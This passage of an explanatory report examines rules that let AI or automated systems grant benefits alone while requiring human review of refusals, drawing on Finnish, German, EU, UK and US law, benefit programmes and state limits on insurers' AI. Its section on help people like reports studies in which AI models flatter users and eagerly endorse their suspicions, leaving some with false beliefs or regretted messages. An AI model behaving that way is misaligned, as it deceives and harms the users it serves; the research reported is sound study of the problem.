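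Reviewers or software can spot a partial grant by comparing what someone asked for with what they got. The greater danger is that exempting grants from review will encourage token grants. An office could save the cost of reviewing refusals by having its AI grant €1 to every applicant it would otherwise refuse. Having a person review the withheld part of each decision would prevent this.

### Help that people like

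People can get exactly the help they asked for, enjoy it and still end up worse off. Flattery is the best-studied example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either flattered them or didn't. On seven-point scales, those who got flattering answers were about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were half a point more inclined to use it again.

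The experiment measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the flattered participants actually made up with fewer people. Some of them may have been in the right, but the researchers decided who was flattered, so differences in who was to blame are unlikely to explain the result.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for related harms in ordinary use. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It treats people as disempowered when their beliefs are false, or when their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to draft a comment on a planned development, and submit it without noticing that it misstates their position. By this definition, relying on an AI for advice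 is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill one no longer needs.

Another Claude model read the conversations and rated how likely each was to have such effects. The most common severe rating was for false beliefs, and it applied to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. However, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle got at least a moderate rating for one of the three kinds of harm. Often the user suspected something about another person and the AI enthusiastically agreed.

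In some conversations, the harm had visibly happened. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270, users had apparently acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a further 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. Most still held those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues consider both figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the AI.

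The ratings are rough. The researchers report that the model came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is an easy test to pass. A stranger's values are also hard to judge from a single conversation. Even so, an expression of regret is fairly direct evidence that the help went wrong.

The people who sent those messages had presumably read them first. Many agents rely on the user's approval before a sensitive action, and here that check failed because the users liked what they saw. An outside reviewer would have struggled to spot the problem too, since a break-up message reads much the same whether or not its sender will regret it. Someone who read the whole conversation might have noticed that the user had stopped writing anything without help. But few people would want a stranger to read such conversations, and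 a reviewer picking conversations at random would have to read more than 5,000 to find one that led to a regretted action.

User ratings would not have helped either. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. It was a better warning sign if the user was in crisis, was strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Harm was more common where these signs were stronger, so a company could use them to decide when its AI should slow down or suggest talking to someone else. But the company would then be testing the user's situation, and the test would apply whether the AI's next answer looked like a benefit or a burden.

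### Harmless one at a time

In spring 2020 the US Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program to keep small businesses going through the pandemic. Private lenders made loans that the government forgave if the businesses spent the money on wages and certain other costs. To get the money out quickly, the programme let lenders rely largely on what applicants certified about themselves. The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. Businesses that came too late got nothing until Congress added more, although no lender had found them ineligible.

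*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) looked for signs of false loan applications, including unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, and implausibly high pay per employee. The signs were concentrated among certain online lenders, and by 2021 suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as common as at the start of the programme. The government forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as others. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, estimated potential fraud in this and a second pandemic loan scheme at more than $200 billion, while the agency itself estimated likely fraud across its pandemic programmes at $36 billion.

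Fast approval also did a lot of good. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell et al., 2024) found that Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated lenders, and that conventional banks lent more to these businesses after automating. Sending every approval to a loan officer would probably have brought back some of the delay and prejudice that automation had removed.

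It might not have stopped much of the fraud, either. A business registered at someone's home is normal, and a loan officer who sees one file at a time won't know that nine others have given the same address. Software that compares applications can easily find this. The fourfold rise is what one would expect if dishonest applicants learn where approval is easy. So an office that lets an AI approve applications alone needs to check a sample of grants, watch the totals, and be ready to suspend automatic approval.

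Personal agents could cause a similar problem without any fraud. If one gym member has an agent that books a class as soon as booking opens, hardly anyone will notice. If 200 members have one, people who book by hand may never get a place. A person reviewing the bookings one by one would find nothing wrong, because each one follows the gym's rules. The gym could respond by reserving some places or holding a draw.

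The effects of small favours may also add up over a person's life. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly act on judgements that aren't their own will end up in circumstances they wouldn't have chosen, possibly without realising it. They didn't test this, since they studied single conversations and didn't follow anyone over time.

### A narrower definition of benefit

A defender of the rule could reply that most of these actions were never really benefits. The rule could let an AI act alone only if the outcome imposes no duty on the recipient and affects nobody else. Some legal systems use a similar test to decide which transactions a child can make without a parent. The table applies this test to the six kinds of hidden burden.

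| Hidden burden | Does the narrow definition exclude it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A later cost to the recipient, as with Carer's Allowance | Yes | Carers must report changes and repay overpayments |
| A cost to a third party, as on the gym waitlist | Yes | The stranger lost a place |
| An unwanted benefit, such as the U2 album | No | It imposed no duty and affected nobody else |
| A partial grant, such as €4,000 of €6,000 | No | The part the office pays may meet both conditions |
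| Help that people like but that harms them | Partly | A message to a partner affects someone else, but flattery may affect only the user |
| Actions that do harm only in total | Partly | A loan imposes a duty, but a small gift from a large budget seems to affect nobody |

The definition completely excludes two of the six and partly excludes two more. Requiring that the person asked for the outcome would deal with unwanted benefits, and requiring that they get all of it would deal with partial grants. Flattery would still meet the definition, because people ask for it and get it in full.

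A strict reading of the definition would also take away most of the AI's freedom to act. Welfare benefits commonly come with a duty to report changes in circumstances, so most awards would need review. A one-off housing grant might impose no duty, but it uses money that other applicants need. The imaginary office with 1,000 applications a month would have to review nearly all of them, and its backlog would return.

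Personal agents would have little left to do if they could only take actions that burden no one. Of the errands Forlini lists for OpenAI's agents, only unsubscribing from email lists clearly qualifies. Ordering groceries creates a duty to pay, and booking a class takes a place that someone else might want. An agent could also sort its user's files, summarise documents and draft letters for the user to send, although the messages that Claude's users regretted also began as drafts.

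A looser definition would be more practical. It would let the AI impose a duty the person had knowingly accepted, and affect other people as long as it took nothing they already had. An agent could then order groceries on request and book a free place in a class, but it still couldn't cancel a stranger's booking. The housing office could pay grants from its budget without reviewing each one.

But the looser definition would include Carer's Allowance again, because carers agree to report changes when they claim. One could object that they didn't knowingly accept this duty, since Sayce found that the department had left them unable to tell what they had to report. An AI that relied on the department's guidance would have had no reason to suspect this when it made the award. Its first useful warning would have come later, when the tax authority reported that a carer's pay had gone over the limit.

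## How do public authorities apply the rule to automated decisions?

Finnish customs law contains perhaps the clearest official version of the benefit-burden rule. It allows a computer to grant an importer's request for review but not to refuse it. The rule covers few cases, however, and elsewhere in Finnish government computers routinely turn down requests and issue tax bills. Other countries also treat favourable and adverse decisions differently, mostly in deciding who gets reasons, a hearing or an appeal. US Social Security has at times done the opposite, checking approvals more closely than refusals.

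### Automatic grants in Finland

Finland's tax authority automated decisions for years before any general law allowed it. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the practice unlawful, and in 2023 parliament added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act (Suomen säädöskokoelma, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta*, 2023). The chapter lets an authority automate a decision if nothing in the case requires individual judgment, or if an official has already made the necessary judgments. The automated decision must follow rules that people wrote beforehand on the basis of the law.

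Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) explain in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* that these conditions exclude machine learning from fully automated decisions, although officials may still use it as an aid. The conditions apply to grants as well as refusals, so a favourable outcome is generally not enough for Finland to let a computer decide alone. For example, if a housing applicant's file is so thin that the office could reasonably decide either way, a caseworker has to look at it, even if the office will grant the application.

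Section 53f, on legal remedies, introduces the distinction between favourable and adverse decisions. An authority may automate a decision about a person only if that person can request a free review of the whole decision. The authority that made the decision, or one that shares responsibility for the same data, handles the review, and under section 53e it may not automate the answer. The authority need not offer a review if the computer grants a claim that doesn't concern another party. The general law therefore allows automated refusals but guarantees human review to anyone who asks for it. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, for instance, tells people that they can seek a review of an automated negative decision.

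The customs rule applies at this second stage. An amendment to the Customs Act, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki tullilain 88 §:n muuttamisesta* (2023), makes an exception to the ban on automated reviews. Since January 2024, a computer may decide a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, provided it grants the request. The Finnish Government explained in its bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), that automation cannot endanger people's legal protection if it can only grant their requests in full. A request that customs would refuse even in part goes to an official. Under a similar rule, a caseworker would make the whole decision if a housing applicant were to receive only €4,000 of the €6,000 she requested.

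The exception doesn't cover requests from the customs ombudsman, an official who can challenge customs decisions on the state's behalf. Granting such a request would give the ombudsman the requested outcome but could cost the importer money. The bill also allows the authorities to send a random sample of automated cases to officials as a quality check, which should catch some wrongly granted requests that nobody reports.

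In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 88/2022 vp* (2022), Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) doubted that the exception would be used much, because handling a request for review properly usually takes individual judgment, which would rule out automation. It also objected that the government planned to pick cases by secret risk criteria, such as unusually large or small figures, and that the bill explained this in its commentary but left it out of the proposed law. And it worried that people would have to simplify their claims and shorten their explanations to fit an electronic form. This last objection applies to automatic approval generally. If only simple requests get quick approval, applicants have a reason to leave out whatever complicates their case.

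The committee was willing to accept risk-based automation for correcting obvious mistakes if the law itself set out the criteria. The final acts do so, and they go further than the original proposal by also letting a computer grant a request that is obviously well-founded according to the authority's risk assessment. The tax version, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), explicitly exempts such requests from the usual test of requiring no individual judgment. There is no matching exception for requests that look obviously unfounded. The benefit-burden rule therefore has an independent effect here, because Finland lets a computer approve requests in cases where it would not let one refuse them.

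### Automatic burdens in Finland

Most of Finland's automated decisions don't involve reviews. According to the Finnish Government, the tax authority makes more than 16 million decisions a year. It fully automates about 5 million of its 5.5 million personal income tax decisions and more than 2 million of its 2.2 million property tax decisions. In 2021 it also made about 75,000 estimated assessments, nearly all automatically, for businesses that had failed to report taxes such as VAT. Many of these decisions set what people owe, so the benefit-burden rule would require a person to check them first. The government argued that this would take a disproportionate number of staff and wouldn't make the decisions more accurate, since most of them apply fixed tax rates to undisputed figures.

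That seems right for a routine tax bill, but less so for penalties. When the government drafted the legislation, Finland's transport agency was automatically issuing about 100,000 surcharges a year, averaging €325, for unregistered changes of vehicle ownership, without hearing the owners first. The agency's system automatically refunded the surcharge once an owner registered the vehicle. The government conceded that the refunds made the penalty nearly pointless, but they also limited the harm from issuing it without a hearing.

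Finnish law permits some automatic refusals without the usual right to a free review. For example, the tax authority may automatically refuse a request for extra time to file a return because the request arrived after the deadline. Involving an official would delay that decision and add little to it.

For payment plans, the same bill proposed a compromise that other authorities could copy. People who ask online to pay their tax in instalments could say they don't want a computer to decide. The computer could then still agree to the plan, but only an official could refuse it. The government wanted to offer human involvement at the outset because these decisions can't be appealed. The benefit-burden rule would therefore apply only to people who choose it. This saves officials' time when people don't mind an automatic refusal, but it will do little for those who tick boxes without reading them.

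A rule about remedies can limit which outcomes are automated, as it did at the immigration service. People who disagree with the service's decisions have traditionally had to appeal to a court, which doesn't satisfy section 53f. Under the general law, the service could therefore automate only favourable decisions with no co-applicant, such as some residence permits for students and researchers. To allow automated refusals too, the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle Maahanmuuttoviraston automaattisen päätöksenteon oikaisuvaatimusta koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022) proposed a free internal review for certain work permits and the EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers. The government chose types of permit with high approval rates so that reviews wouldn't overload the service.

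Applicants might well prefer this to the benefit-burden rule. They would lose the guarantee that an official had looked at their case before it was refused, but they could have an official review the refusal for free and could explain what the first decision got wrong. Applicants who don't know about the review or can't meet its deadline would be worse off.

Finland's employment services try to involve people earlier, before their cases are decided. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), the decision that introduced automated statements on jobseekers' entitlement to unemployment benefit, provides that an official will read any comment a jobseeker volunteers beforehand. This takes little work when most people have nothing to add, and it lets the official learn facts that are missing from the file.

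Finland and Hungary restrict automation further when more than one party is involved. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, Hungary bars automated decisions if any party has an opposing interest, and gives people five days to ask for a full procedure if they are unhappy with an automated result. But a "party" is someone with a recognised legal stake in the case, which may include a neighbour who objects to a building permit but usually not the next household on a waiting list. These rules therefore leave out many of the third parties whom an AI's action can burden.

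Even when discretion is banned, the computer's decisions still involve some judgment. Mäntylä and colleagues note that the people who write the rules make choices, and that it isn't always clear whether a legal term leaves room for discretion. For example, someone who writes a rule that approves every rent below a certain figure makes one judgment that applies to thousands of applicants.

### Favourable and burdensome acts in Germany

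German administrative law distinguished favourable from burdensome acts long before authorities automated them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 uses the distinction in several places, with a different result in each.

Section 28 requires an authority to let people comment on the relevant facts before it interferes with their rights. The Federal Administrative Court has generally applied this requirement when an authority takes away something a person already has, but not when it refuses an application, though many legal scholars disagree. On the court's reading, the authority must hear a tenant whose housing payment is about to stop, but not a new applicant. The benefit-burden rule would protect both. Section 28 also lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions by automatic means, whereas the benefit-burden rule would add protection in that situation.

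Section 39, on reasons, is closer to Finland's rule on remedies. Authorities must normally explain a written decision, but they needn't if they grant an application without interfering with anyone else's rights. Favourable decisions are therefore less fully documented, which makes wrong ones harder to find later.

Under section 48, a mistaken favour is harder to undo than a mistaken burden. An authority may withdraw an unlawful burden at any time, but it generally cannot take back an unlawful award of money if the recipient relied on it in good faith and has already spent it. Recipients lose this protection if they obtained the award by deception or false information, or if they knew it was unlawful or were grossly negligent in not knowing. British carers who must repay overpaid allowances would presumably welcome such a rule, but it also means that the public may never recover money awarded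 by mistake. A legal system that gives recipients stronger protection therefore has more reason to check awards before making them.

Section 35a allows a fully automated decision, whether favourable or unfavourable, if another law permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for assessment. Unlike Finland, Germany doesn't require the system to follow rules written by people. Mäntylä and colleagues see a risk that systems that learn from data will be less predictable. Section 24 separately requires authorities that use automation to take account of important facts people give them that the automatic process would otherwise miss.

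Some acts favour one person and burden another. A building permit, for example, benefits the landowner but may reduce a neighbour's daylight. German law lets a neighbour whose rights are affected challenge the permit, and if the authority revokes it in response, section 50 removes the owner's usual protection against withdrawal. In effect, the owner can't rely on the permit while the neighbour is still contesting it.

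### Adverse effects or any effects?

Data protection laws differ in which automated decisions they cover. Some cover only decisions that harm the person, and others cover any decision with a significant effect.

| Law | Do favourable decisions count? | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Only if they "significantly affect" the person | A ban, unless a law authorises the decision and offers human intervention |
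| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes | A ban, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law |
| UK general rules, after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes | Automation allowed in most cases, with a right to human intervention |
| UK rules for police and similar bodies | No | Similar safeguards, for adverse decisions only |
| Australia's Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Yes | A duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies |
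| Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, as passed | Its right of appeal covers only adverse decisions | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal |

In Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the word "adverse" qualifies only a decision's legal effects, so a favourable decision can still fall under the article if it affects someone significantly in another way. The article is nevertheless often cited as a rule about adverse decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR omits "adverse", and EU data protection regulators' guidance on Article 22 gives both entitlement to a social benefit and denial of one as examples of a legal effect.

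National legislators have sometimes restored the distinction. Finland wrote its chapter on automation under Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law, and required a human remedy only where the computer doesn't grant the claim. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if it gives the customer what they asked for. The insurer can also apply binding fee scales for medical treatment automatically, but a customer whose claim isn't met in full can then insist on a person's involvement.

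Before the 2025 act, British law required organisations to have one of a few specific justifications for making significant decisions by automation alone. Now most need only provide safeguards, by telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, and they apply to grants as well as refusals. An automatic award of a disability benefit could therefore face stricter rules than an automatic refusal of a parking permit.

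Covering favourable decisions makes most sense in a transparency law. Australia's new duties cover decisions whether they affect someone "adversely or beneficially", but they only require an organisation to publish information about its use of computers, and nobody has to wait for a review. If the law covered only refusals, a company could keep quiet about a program that gives some customers better terms than others, because those customers would have received a benefit. The other customers might never learn that there had been a decision.

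But a right to appeal can reasonably cover only adverse decisions, as it did in Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205. Companies that used AI to decide against someone in areas such as jobs, loans or housing had to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Like most of the laws in the table, the act placed human review after the decision. The legislature took up the subject again in 2026 in SB 26-189.

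### Two ways of checking Social Security awards

The US Social Security Administration has followed the benefit-burden rule at one stage of its disability claims process and something like the opposite at another. State agencies make the first decision on a claim, under federal rules. Claimants who are denied, and usually denied again on reconsideration, can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

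At the hearing stage, the agency's regulations allow a staff attorney to read the file before the hearing and award benefits without a judge, provided the decision is fully favourable. If the attorney can't award everything claimed, the case goes to the judge. Social Security introduced this in 1995, let it lapse in 2000 and revived it in 2007, both times to shorten the queue for hearings. Because the attorneys are human, the arrangement is a precedent for exempting approvals from a judge's review, but not for letting a machine decide.

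At the first stage, Congress worried about wrong approvals. The number of disabled workers receiving benefits nearly doubled during the 1970s, to almost 3 million, and many legislators suspected that state agencies were approving claims too easily. A 1980 law required federal staff to check a share of the states' approvals before the first payment. Since 1990 the share has been at least half for the main disability insurance programme, and Congress later extended the checks to adults who claim Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money. The agency must pick, as far as it can, the approvals most likely to be wrong. It doesn't have to check a comparable share of refusals, presumably because refused claimants can appeal, while nobody appeals an award.

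The size of the awards helps to explain this. Suppose a wrong approval costs $1,500 a month for 15 years, or $270,000 in all. If, as in the earlier illustration, 2 per cent of approvals are wrong and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, each review prevents an average loss of 0.7 × 0.02 × $270,000 = $3,780, so it would save money even if it cost several hundred dollars.

The hearing stage also needed some checking. Social Security told Congress in 2012 that its reviewers had examined 3,692 wholly or partly favourable decisions by judges and attorneys in the previous financial year, none of which the claimants had appealed. The reviewers took action on about 22 per cent. They could send a case back just for missing evidence or a better explanation, so the figure doesn't show that a fifth of the claimants were ineligible. It also combines judges' and attorneys' decisions, so it doesn't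 show whether the attorneys did worse. But it suggests that a decision can be poorly supported even when nobody complains about it.

Congress has also removed an asymmetry that resembled the benefit-burden rule. In claims involving a mental impairment, the law used to require the Social Security Administration to make reasonable efforts to get a psychiatrist's or psychologist's assessment before refusing a claim, but not before approving one. In 2010 the agency also began to let examiners approve some new claims without a medical expert, if a statistical model it was already using had rated them very likely to succeed. In 2015 Congress extended the requirement for expert assessment to approvals and to physical impairments. The agency phased out its exception, though it still uses the model to move strong claims to the front of the queue.

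### Renewals and visas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, makes it easier for a state to renew coverage than to end it, which should prevent many wrongful losses of coverage. When a renewal is due, federal rules require the state first to check the data it already has, such as wage records. If the data show that someone still qualifies, the state must renew the coverage without asking for anything. If the data don't show this, the state must ask for information, allow time for a reply, consider whether the person qualifies on other grounds, and give notice before it ends the coverage.

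In 2023, states were rechecking the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid, after keeping people enrolled during the pandemic. In many states, the computer system tested a household as a unit, although children can qualify at higher incomes than their parents. If the data were enough to renew a child but not a parent, the system renewed neither and sent the family a form. If the family didn't return it, the child lost coverage too. That September, the federal government announced that 29 states and Washington, DC, had made this kind of error, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

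The states had a rule that favoured automatic approval, but their systems applied it to the wrong unit. Reviewing each termination beforehand could have helped, because a caseworker who looked at the child's record would have seen that the child qualified. But the federal procedure relies mainly on forms and notices, and a family that has moved may receive neither. According to the health research organisation KFF, about seven in ten of those who lost coverage in the wider round of renewals lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. Many of them may no longer have qualified, but the states hadn't established that. A rule about refusals can miss such cases, just as it can miss the housing office's requests for payslips.

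Canada's immigration department uses patterns learned from officers' past decisions in a way that Finland's general law would not allow. Its system for visitor visas sorts applications by rules based partly on these patterns, and for the most routine ones it can find the applicant eligible without an officer's assessment. The department began using the system in 2018 for applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended it to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. Canada's government-wide policy sets safeguards by a system's level of impact, but the department has also limited what this system can decide. According to the department, the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

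Even so, an officer still checks whether there are security, criminal or other grounds for keeping the applicant out, and makes the final decision. Canada therefore automates one favourable finding and leaves a person to handle the part of the decision where a mistaken approval could endanger others. Applicants whom the system doesn't approve go to an officer for a full assessment, which protects them from an automatic refusal but usually takes longer. If the patterns in past decisions reflect officers' prejudices, some groups will wait longer than others, and applicants will have no refusal to point to as the cause of the delay.

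## What has happened where insurers' AI may approve care but not refuse it?

Several US states now limit health insurers' software much as Canada limits its visa software, which may find an applicant eligible but never refuses one. At least twelve states have passed laws on insurers' use of AI since 2024. Most of these laws let software approve care but require a person to take some part in a refusal. They are less clear about what that person must do, and a reviewer who signs whatever the software proposes gives the patient little protection.

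### From a doctor's request to an insurer's answer

In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Suppose a doctor wants a patient who has had a stroke to spend 21 days in a rehabilitation hospital. The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with the patient's records. The insurer checks that the plan covers this kind of care, then uses its written criteria for medical necessity to judge from the records whether this patient needs it. If the request meets the criteria, the insurer approves it. If not, the request usually goes to a nurse and then a physician, who can approve it, ask for more records, offer less care (such as 10 days), or refuse. The doctor can then argue the case with the insurer's physician, and the patient can appeal.

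AI can find the relevant facts in a patient's records, match them to the criteria for coverage, approve the clear cases and draft letters for the rest. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68 per cent were using or exploring AI to approve requests for care, but only 12 per cent were using or exploring it to refuse them.

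Those figures come from the insurers and depend on what counts as refusing. If software approves 80 of 100 requests and passes the other 20 to a physician with a note that they don't meet the criteria, the insurer can truthfully report that its AI refused none, even if the physician then refuses all 20 based on the note.

### What the states forbid

California treated approvals and refusals differently long before it regulated AI. An insurer's ordinary staff could approve a request, but only a licensed clinician could refuse or reduce it on medical grounds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) applied the same idea to software from January 2025. Under the bill, an AI or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician competent in the clinical issues must decide whether care is medically necessary,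 after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

Later laws often have weaker wording. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits using an algorithm as the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. On its own, such a clause would allow a refusal based almost entirely on software, as long as something else contributed, which might be only an employee's click. Nebraska closes part of this gap by separately requiring a physician to make adverse decisions, or a clinician from the same field as the person requesting the care if that person isn't a physician.

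The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) also combines the two approaches. AI may not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, and only a licensed clinician may refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. The bill is unusual in expressly allowing algorithms to approve requests. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* lets AI do an initial review but requires any refusal to come from a clinician in the same or a similar specialty.

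Texas and Georgia dropped the "sole basis" wording while their bills were under discussion. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* contained it when introduced, but the enacted law forbids an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", and it defines such systems to include those that only suggest or recommend a decision. The final version of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* forbids AI to issue a refusal until a person has carried out a review "in which a clinical peer participates". The peer could participate without making the decision, though the law also forbids AI to override the peer's judgement.

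The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise "independent medical judgment", without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The bill doesn't mention AI, and its rule has the advantage of covering poor recommendations from people as well as from programs.

| State and year | Limit on AI | The human's part in a refusal | Delay and lesser care |
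|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | May not refuse care on medical necessity | A competent clinician decides | The ban covers both |
| Nebraska, 2025 | Not the "sole basis" | A physician or clinical peer decides | The AI clause covers both, and a late answer counts as approval |
| Texas, 2025 | May play no part in a refusal | The AI clause doesn't specify | The AI clause names neither |
| Arizona, 2025 | None specific to AI | The medical director reviews each refusal | The law names neither |
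| Washington, 2026 | Not the "sole means" | A licensed clinician decides | The AI clause covers both, and patients can appeal against lesser care |
| Iowa, 2026 | Not the "sole basis" | A clinician in a similar specialty decides | The AI clause covers both, but the clinician requirement omits delay |
| Georgia, 2026 | No refusal before a human review | A clinical peer takes part | The AI clause names neither |

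Delay is the hardest of these to regulate. Software that sends a request to a physician instead of approving it at once has delayed the patient's care, so a strict ban on delay would permit only instant approval. California's law doesn't define "delay". Legislators presumably meant software that holds up a request while nobody is deciding it.

Nebraska has a more practical solution, which is to treat care as authorised if the insurer misses its deadline. The insurer then can't gain by leaving a request in a queue. The deadline is seven days for a request that isn't urgent, but the seven days begin only when the insurer has all the information it needs. A demand for more records can therefore still postpone the decision, like the housing office's request for payslips.

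Offering the stroke patient 10 days instead of 21 is clearly a modification in California. Iowa's term is "downgrade", which covers moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue or changing the treatment to a "lower-level" service, so 10 days in the same hospital may not count. Washington treats approval of a less intensive service as an adverse decision that the patient can appeal, and a rule meant to cover partial approvals should do the same.

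Many of these restrictions apply only to decisions about medical necessity. In California, software may still deny a request on its own because the plan excludes the treatment. That seems reasonable when the exclusion is clear, but it gives insurers a reason to describe medical disagreements as questions of coverage.

### Plans beyond the states' reach

Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. These self-insured plans cover roughly two-thirds of Americans with insurance through an employer. ERISA, a 1974 federal law, exempts these plans from most state insurance law. Two people with the same insurer may therefore have different rights over how it uses AI to decide on their care.

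The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has proposed a way around this, which Monahan (2026) describes as clever in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. States would regulate the software as a product and require its makers to prove that it works before selling it, much as makers of medical devices must. Oliva concedes that courts might still side with the employers' plans. Her proposal would also require testing how the software approves care, which a rule about refusals does not.

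Since 2024, a federal rule has required a clinician to review refusals on medical necessity by Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older and disabled people. Washington State left its Medicaid managed care plans out of its new law for now, although the legislature declared that people on low incomes deserve the same protection. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order meant to stop most state regulation of AI. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that a challenge to the order would probably succeed (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*).

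### Medicare's experiment with checking approvals

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial will run in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. It applies to selected treatments, including spinal injections for pain, artificial skin for slow-healing wounds, and one kind of knee surgery.

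In each state, a private company uses AI to help examine the requests. Doctors can treat first without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The trial therefore adds a check to payments that Medicare used to make automatically. That check follows the benefit-burden rule, because software can help approve a request but a clinician must review every refusal.

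The companies earn a share of the money they save by refusing care. Suppose a company's share is 10 per cent and the treatment costs $5,000. The company earns $500 if its refusal stands and nothing if it approves the treatment. If a wrong refusal has a one in five chance of being reversed, the company still earns $400 from it on average, before any penalty. Nebraska forbids insurers' review companies to take payment based on the number of denials, but state law doesn't govern Medicare.

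CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out several safeguards against this temptation. A company loses its payment if the doctor wins on appeal or successfully resubmits the request. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of handling each attempt but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments for inaccurate ones or remove the company from the trial. The audits matter most, because the other safeguards depend on a doctor or patient continuing to appeal or resubmit.

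By June 2026 the trial had drawn complaints of errors and delays. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a KFF Health News report, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. In February he arrived and learned he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, bringing his total driving time to ten hours. The clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, but he didn't go.

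One patient's story can't show how common such delays are, or whether the software caused this one. Curry got his injection, and his burden came from having to request approval at all, so a clinician's review of refusals would not have helped him. Some of the early delay was administrative. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warned that requests might take longer than 72 hours until the companies had opened their online portals.

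CMS plans to compare the six states with a matched group elsewhere. It will count the selected treatments, measure their cost, and check whether doctors switch to substitutes. Savings alone would prove little, because wrongly refusing care also saves money.

### When the approval is the mistake

CMS justifies the trial partly as a way to protect patients, because an approval can lead to treatment that does them no good. The knee surgery on its list is an example. Surgeons used to wash out and trim arthritic knees to relieve pain. In a study published in 2002, researchers randomly assigned 180 patients to either the real operation or a sham one in which the surgeon only made small cuts in the skin. The real operation relieved pain no better than the sham, yet it carries the ordinary risks of surgery. Approving it therefore doesn't benefit the patient, even though the doctor asked for it and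 the patient may be grateful.

Medicare's spending on artificial skin rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, which shows how much a lack of checks can cost. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that spending per person ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma because both prices and use differed. Differences in how severe patients' wounds were seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

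Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should refuse care because they have sworn to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). That oath would also be a reason to have a physician review an approval for useless surgery. California's law also forbids insurers' software to harm patients "directly or indirectly", which in principle covers harm from approvals, but it doesn't require a clinician to check any of them.

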